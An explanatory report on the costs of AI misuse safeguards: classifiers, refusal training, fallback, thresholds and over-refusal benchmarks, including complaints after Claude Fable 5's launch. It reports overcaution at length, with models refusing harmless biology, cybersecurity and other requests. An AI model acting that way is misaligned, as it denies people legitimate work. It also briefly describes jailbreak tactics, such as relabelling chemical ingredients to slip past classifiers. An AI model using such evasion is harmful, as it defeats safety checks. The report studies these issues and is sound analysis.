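# Commercial costs of misuse safeguards in deployed AI products

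## What are misuse safeguards, and how can they cost a company money?

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI companies take to stop people from using their products to cause harm, for example by writing malicious software or developing a biological weapon. Companies train their models to decline certain requests (refusal training). They run classifiers, separate and usually smaller automated systems that label requests or answers as allowed or not. They also monitor accounts for signs of abuse and restrict who may use a product and for what. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all combine several of these measures.

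Refusal training alone does not reliably stop determined users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own, and adding classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

The cost of such protection can determine whether a company uses a safeguard at all. An earlier prototype of the same system withstood 183 people who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it. Anthropic still concluded that such a system might not be practical to deploy, because it refused too many harmless queries and took too much computing power to run.

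### The path of one request

Suppose a security engineer asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for weaknesses in an employer's software.

The checks begin before the engineer types anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defenses against fraudulent account creation. Companies also sort the customers they admit by risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company considers higher risk, so two people can send OpenAI the same question and get different answers.

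The input classifier comes next. In Anthropic's 2025 design, this was a separate language model that read the prompt. Newer systems start with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute. It reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. On Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which assesses the request and the answer together. The checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the engineer never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains.

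If the request gets through, the trained model may still decline it. Anthropic also has a middle course it calls response steering. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the prompt that change the model's response.

The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain why it must check the question too. Attackers had got models to call chemical ingredients "food flavorings", which makes an answer look harmless on its own. The paper's classifier therefore evaluates the growing answer in batches, alongside the question, and a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

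*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter called Jev, sorts the results of such a chain into four outcomes: the filter blocks the input, the model refuses, the filter blocks the output, or the user gets an answer. Anthropic has added fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If a classifier flags the engineer's question as offensive hacking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the conversation stays with that model until the engineer switches back. Anthropic argued at Fable 5's launch that users are far better off with such an answer than with an outright refusal. Software that calls the model through Anthropic's developer interface gets fallback only if the developer has set it up; otherwise, the request stops. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries still trigger fallback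 in the newest version.

Some misuse is only visible across many requests, so monitoring continues after the model responds. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for patterns in an account, such as an automated influence campaign. It may then warn the customer or close the account. Anthropic initially required Fable 5 customers to let it store their traffic for 30 days, partly for this monitoring.

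### Direct and indirect costs

Building and running a safeguard has direct costs in computing, delay and staff, whether or not it ever blocks anyone. Indirect costs come from what customers can no longer do and how they react.

| Layer | Direct costs | Indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Fraud detection, identity checks | Customers who give up at sign-up, or get stricter treatment than they deserve |
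| Refusal training | Training and testing | Harmless requests that the model declines |
| Input and output classifiers | Computing on every request, added delay, research and retraining | Harmless requests that the product blocks or diverts |
| Fallback | Computing for a second attempt | Weaker answers than the customer wanted |
| Later monitoring | Storage, analysts, human review | Wrongly closed accounts, customers who cannot accept data storage |
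| Usage restrictions | Legal and policy staff | Contracts that customers never sign |

Safeguards can add to a company's computing costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that checking all traffic with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a product. Probes are attractive mainly because they reduce this cost by reusing numbers the main model has already computed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, although that monitor targets unauthorized actions by the model itself, not misuse by customers. OpenAI also warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

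Staff costs are harder to see from outside. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cost includes whatever those people would otherwise have built. Anthropic also employs a team that rules on edge cases and audits the classifiers, according to its *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*.

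A safeguard can also delay a launch. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against both misuse and unauthorized behavior by the model. Anthropic instead released Fable 5 with a very crude classifier that blocked almost everything about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Releasing early let Anthropic sell the model sooner, but in its first two months Fable 5 turned away some harmless questions that a better classifier would have allowed.

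Customers pay part of the direct cost. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 before any output appears, Anthropic still charges for the request, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore be charged without getting an answer. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far, then pays separately for the fallback answer, with a credit for only part of the repeated work.

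Indirect costs start when safeguards prevent customers from doing some of their work. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development because so many of those requests are dual-use, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful work. In September 2026, Anthropic released updated models with looser safeguards after customers complained about how often its models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

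Other customers leave or never sign because of a company's safeguards. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon that began when the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned prospective shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The warning was about a possible loss and did not measure one. Lost sales are harder to measure than computing costs because customers who choose another product seldom explain why.

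### Thresholds, errors and the safety margin

The classifiers these companies use typically produce a score, which for a probe is a number between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, τ, and the product intervenes whenever the score exceeds τ.

A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or diverts, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. For a given classifier, lowering τ reduces false negatives but increases false positives. This trade-off is especially difficult in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. For example, an attacker could send the engineer's question word for word.

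Developers consider harmless users when they set the threshold τ. Cunningham and colleagues chose an acceptable refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

A second check eases the trade-off. If the first classifier sends suspicious requests to that check instead of refusing them, its threshold can be low, because a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't deny a customer an answer. In a month-long trial, the first-stage probe in Anthropic's system passed on about 5.5% of live traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

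Adding layers can also increase false refusals, since any one layer can block a request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever layer is responsible. One defense in the study, a prompt that primes the model to refuse, blocks nothing by itself, but it raised the share of unanswered prompts from 8% to 39% in a test of 100 harmless prompts.

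Some false positives are deliberate. Classifiers miss things and attackers find ways around them, so Anthropic also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get an answer to something inside the margin without reaching the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The day after the release, a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

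A company can shrink the safety margin by accepting more risk or by building a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more precisely. In August 2026, Anthropic did the latter for biology by rewriting the rules for what its classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. Two months earlier, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more routine coding and debugging.

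### Why most blocks can be mistakes

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. In an illustrative example, a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the rest. It therefore blocks about 500 harmless requests and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

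- Harmful requests blocked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500
- Share of all blocks that are errors: 500 ÷ 509.5 ≈ 98%

The classifier lets 99.95% of harmless requests through, yet about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Catching all 10 harmful requests would barely change that share. To lower it to 50%, the company would have to cut the false positive rate about fiftyfold, to about 0.001%. The base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, matters just as much. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would block 950 of them and the same 500 harmless ones, so only about a third of its blocks would be errors.

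The classifier can be worth using even though 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The company in the example blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Leaving aside computing and staff costs, that is worthwhile if one harmful request would do more than 53 times as much damage as one wrongly blocked request. Help with a biological weapon would easily do that much damage, while help with a spam email may not. However, the company itself loses the annoyed customers, while most of the damage from an attack falls on others.

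### Why published rates do not line up

Companies use different units to report how often their safeguards intervene. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is a share of queries. Anthropic's 2025 system raised refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The company said at Fable 5's launch that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and in August it announced 85% fewer fallbacks on biology. Axios reported the biology figure alongside a roughly 60% reduction in cybersecurity interventions per session, a cut that applied only to some users.

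A safeguard's false positive rate can be much higher when measured per session than per request. An AI agent working on a large program could easily generate 100 requests in a session. With a false positive rate of 0.05% per request, and if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in that session would be 1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

In practice, errors are not random. A virologist may trigger the safeguards in every session while a novelist never does, so the average error rate can be low even if the product is useless to one profession. Flagged text also stays in the conversation, where it can trigger the classifier again. Rates for a single subject are a poor guide to the total. If biology accounted for a tenth of all fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by only 8.5%.

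Researchers also mix units. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. But they also report that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, and compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

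## How often do models trained to refuse turn away harmless requests?

Current models rarely refuse everyday harmless questions. In August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each refused less than 3% of the questions on an older test of this kind. Refusals are much more common when a harmless request resembles a dangerous one, and people in some professions routinely make such requests. In a May 2026 test of ordinary protein design, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 91.5% across models.

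### How refusal training produces over-refusal

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The model may learn what those requests look like rather than what makes them harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". This is an everyday question about stopping a computer program, but a model could misread it as a question about killing a snake. Training a model to reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject more harmless ones like this.

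*XSTest* (2023), the first test suite for this problem, attributed refusals of harmless requests to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. One version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying the question was not meaningful. Other requests are harder to judge, such as one in *OR-Bench* (2024) from a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. An answer that helps the shopkeeper could also help a thief.

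Individual words only partly explain which requests models refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 2,390 cybersecurity prompts models would refuse. A method that looked only for attack-related words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a prompt's meaning, scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned that whole topics are dangerous, including ones that defenders have to discuss, such as malware, so developers cannot fix the problem by removing a few words from a list.

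Mentioning a group of people can also trigger refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, because a reply might seem discriminatory.

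### Benchmark scores for current models

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model prompts they consider harmless and counting how many it refuses. The two best-known early benchmarks are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

A simple way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this can overcount or undercount them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared this method with the judgment of two other AI models on 7,664 harmless and harmful prompts. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals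 more conversationally, so phrase matching found 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%.

The table shows how often each model refused prompts that the benchmarks' creators labeled harmless. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject is a newer benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
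| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |

Nearly all of these models answer nearly all of XSTest's prompts, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. On harder benchmarks, Anthropic's and OpenAI's smaller models refuse much more often than their larger ones, while Google's smaller model refuses less often than its larger one. The figures for Opus 5 slightly understate its refusals, because Anthropic's classifiers stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before the model could finish a reply. The model refused about 7.5% of the remaining prompts.

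Anthropic's own tests produce far lower rates. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless prompts and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, cites 0.23% for Opus 4.5, with refusals mostly for prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In July 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. That is compatible with a 15.7% refusal rate on FalseReject, because the tests use different prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles unsafe ones more safely, but its safety overview gives no rates.

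Jordan did not test xAI's Grok or any Chinese model. Al Hasan and Biswas tested some older Chinese models on OR-Bench and also measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (China) | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (China) | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B (US) | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B (India) | 40.70% | 11.70% |

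Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). OR-Bench had earlier reported that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The newer result suggests that much over-refusal is avoidable, since Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. A company may still face a trade-off when it adjusts a single model. Differences between developers' models reflect both how strict each developer wants to be and how well it trains its models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The study's judges also disagreed much more about which answers were harmful than about which were refusals.

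### Refusals in professional work

Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 cybersecurity prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided useful detail as well as outright refusals.

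Refusal rates were highest for some of the most important tasks:

- System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack): 43.8%
- Malware analysis: 34.3%
- Vulnerability assessment: 22.7%
- Incident response: 18.9%
- Log analysis: 0%

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. These rates imply that only about 5% of prompts contained such a word, so most of the refused prompts did not contain one.

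Models more often refused students who explained that they were defenders. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% for other prompts. When the researchers removed the claims of authorization from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but this is weak evidence because the other published rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

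*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in criminal law. Small models that an organization can run on its own computers refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. A lawyer or court clerk who explains why a question about a crime is legitimate may therefore make a refusal more likely.

Researchers disagree about what models should do with such explanations. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization and intent into account. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues propose basing the decision on the request's technical content, because stated intent is a poor guide. They would weigh an answer's contribution to an attack, the damage it could do and its technical complexity against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need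 it. This approach avoids rewarding people who lie about their purpose, but when an attacker and a defender send identical requests, a company can tell them apart only by knowing who the customer is.

Biology shows the widest differences between models. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. They sent each request five times to 19 models. They also tested 15 explicit requests to make something more harmful, which any well-trained model should refuse.

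| Model | Harmless human proteins | Dual-use targets | Explicitly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, China) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B (Alibaba, China) | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
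| GLM-5 (Zhipu, China) | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (China) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A model can refuse often without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this ability to distinguish by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for dual-use targets, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the model refuses both equally often. Grok scores 0.787 and Kimi 0.038, although Kimi refuses far more. The score treats refusing dual-use requests as correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. If explicitly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones in the calculation, Gemini's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922.

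The Claude results do not isolate the effect of refusal training. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals referred to safety policy, and the explicitly harmful requests returned a content-filter notice. The researchers therefore treat the results as measurements of Anthropic's whole service, including any filters. They call the jump in refusals of harmless requests from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a step backward, because the service already refused every dual-use request. But they did not try any jailbreaks, so they could not tell whether a wider safety margin had made the service harder to trick.

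Refusal rates also leave out hedged or partial answers. Across most of the models, 20% of requests about harmless proteins ended in refusal, and another 18% got answers of this kind. A scientist can sometimes work with a partial answer, but an automated research system may not be able to, and a refusal at any step can stop the entire job.

### Does safety training lower ability on other tasks?

Refusal training could also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterward, the change is:

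Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

A negative Δ means the model performs worse after safety training, a loss known as a safety tax. For example, if a model solves 80% of a set of math problems before safety training and 76% afterward, the tax is four percentage points. Unlike over-refusal, this loss could affect every customer, including those who never ask about anything sensitive.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found this loss in a two-stage experiment. Reasoning training first made the model better at reasoning but less safe. Safety training then restored its safety, but it lost some of the gain in reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the experiment used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also harmed its general abilities more. Earlier work had found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question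 answering.

Later research has looked for ways to make a reasoning model safe with less damage to its reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning, which seem to do less damage, and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest. *SAVeR$^2$*, from November 2026, first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that meet checkable criteria.

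It is unclear whether such methods can remove the tax completely. The 2025 survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss and reports that a slight loss remained even after the best fixes it covered. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* allows for a tax of zero, so experiments would have to settle the question.

These experiments add safety training to a model that has already learned to reason. They don't measure how much ability safety training takes away from Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose developers can mix safety examples with other training. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 mentions "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. The company could measure the loss more directly by comparing such a version with the released model on math or coding.

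### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a prompt that asked in technical language for the details of an electrical circuit to ignite fireworks material, but it refused a blunter prompt for the same information.

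Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practices on further prompts, and automated graders score each response for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

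r = h × s

A complete but dangerous answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general guidance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior, so the test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier rather than whether the user wants instructions for wrongdoing. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview.

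Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on prompts that the researchers' system classed as malicious. That system tended to be strict, so some of those prompts may have come from users with good reasons to ask. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness and was no less safe.

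In a comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers also found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

Safe completions also made mistakes less serious. Of the unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could cause moderate or high harm. The two models differ in many other ways, so the method may account for only part of the improvement.

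These results do not measure how many harmless requests OpenAI stopped turning away. A response can score 3 out of 4 for helpfulness by offering good alternatives, even if the customer never gets the information they wanted. Some professionals may even get worse answers than before. A licensed fireworks technician is worse off with GPT-5, which left out the circuit details that o3 had supplied and instead offered safety standards and a list of questions for suppliers. Over-refusal also persisted in later models, as the results for GPT-5.5 on protein design and GPT-5.6 Sol on FalseReject show.

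*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model toward explaining its refusals and suggesting constructive alternatives, without changing which requests are allowed.

### From benchmark scores to real losses

Benchmarks cannot measure what share of real requests a product wrongly refuses, because researchers choose prompts that are likely to trigger refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 26.3% of the harmless prompts in the FalseReject benchmark. At that rate, the model would wrongly refuse about 0.026% of all requests to a general chatbot if one in 1,000 resembled those prompts, and about 13% of requests to a specialized product if half did.

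Refusal rates also depend on the instructions a business gives the model. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative versions of their short opening instruction on a subset of their prompts, refusal rates for the three non-Anthropic models they tested varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. A business that writes its own instructions may therefore see refusal rates very different from the published ones.

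Benchmarks count every prompt equally, but one user may lose a few seconds to a refusal and another a day's work. A person can often rephrase a question, but a security team in the middle of an attack may not have time to, and an automated agent may fail.

Testing on real prompts solves only some of these problems. OpenAI's 9,000 prompts came from users, but the researchers selected them because they concerned safety. The cybersecurity prompts came from a competition, where students probably asked about attacks more often than most security staff do. AI companies could estimate the true rate by checking refusals in a random sample of their traffic. Even this sample would miss requests that users no longer send because they expect a refusal.

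## How often do safety classifiers block legitimate work?

A classifier that covers a narrow subject rarely interferes with ordinary use. An Anthropic classifier for questions about weapons of mass destruction flagged about one query in 2,000 in a December 2025 test on real traffic. Claude Fable 5 launched six months later with much broader classifiers, which intervened in just under 5% of all sessions but blocked almost every question about biology.

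### Rates for narrow classifiers

Anthropic's two best-known production rates, 0.38% and 0.05%, measure different things. The 0.38% figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers*, is the increase in refusals after Anthropic added classifiers, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations. It excludes requests the model would have refused anyway.

Those classifiers screened only for chemical weapons. Anthropic also applied the same method to the rules from its earlier jailbreak contest, whose target questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for the chemical-weapons classifiers. Because the method was the same, the difference probably comes from the topics the rules covered.

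Cunningham and colleagues measured the second rate by having their classifiers score real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without blocking any of them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, so the harmless queries it would have refused made up at most 0.05% of the total.

Better classifiers explain only part of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the 2025 design, once rebuilt, refused just 0.073% of queries. The 0.1% limit on WildChat errors that Cunningham and colleagues set is also stricter than it might seem by itself. In 2025, Anthropic accepted up to 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on longer WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on single questions.

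Two intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final design, at 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The researchers preferred the final design because it was much cheaper to run and harder to jailbreak.

Scientists probably face higher refusal rates than these averages. In 2025, refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did, even with all of them tuned to refuse the same share of everyday chats. The probe's score still makes up 55% of the final score for a suspicious exchange.

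### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-funded attackers might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at practical scientific work. Fable 5 would therefore pass most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 until the company had a more precise classifier.

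Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The launch announcement does not contain the figure of 0.05% of queries that some reports give instead. That figure matches the result of the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model with much narrower classifiers, so it does not describe Fable 5.

A classifier can interrupt just under 5% of sessions while flagging a much smaller share of requests. If errors are independent, a classifier that flags 0.1% of requests interrupts 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of sessions with 50 requests. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and session lengths.

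| Requests flagged | 10 requests per session | 50 requests | 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% |

Anthropic's figure could therefore mean that the classifiers flagged 0.1% of requests if each session had 50 requests, or 0.5% if each had 10. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions is also much less likely to notice the classifiers than someone who leaves an AI agent working all afternoon.

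Errors cluster among certain users. If biologists and security specialists account for 4% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt all of those sessions but only 1% of the rest, the overall interruption rate is still just under 5%.

The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false positive rate. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that the company gave no immediate answer when asked for refusal numbers.

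### Complaints after the launch

Customers began to complain within a day. Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. In one, Famulare had typed only "hello!" and the model had not read any files. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguards. Other users told Anthropic that Fable 5 would not help edit a software security specialist's résumé or work on a laboratory management system.

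Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, acknowledged before the release that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Complaints cannot establish a rate, since people who get normal answers seldom report them. But Famulare's ten interrupted sessions in a row are unlikely to have been independent errors. If the classifier interrupted an average of 5% of sessions, a run of ten would happen by chance about once in ten trillion tries. Something about the account, or about text that the software added to every session, must have been triggering the classifier.

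### Results from outside evaluators

Organizations that benchmark AI models provide better evidence because they send a fixed set of tasks and record what happens to each one. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world professional work. The Decoder reported a rate of about 8% on the company's broader Intelligence Index, with most of the fallbacks on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also describes results from other evaluators.

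| Tasks | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests, several on science) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, another evaluator, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers blocked, and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting blocks as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company that chose a model by its overall score could easily miss this problem, which a chemistry publisher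 would encounter immediately.

Falling back to a weaker model reduces the loss from blocked work but does not eliminate it. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The weaker model may account for only part of this gap, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder.

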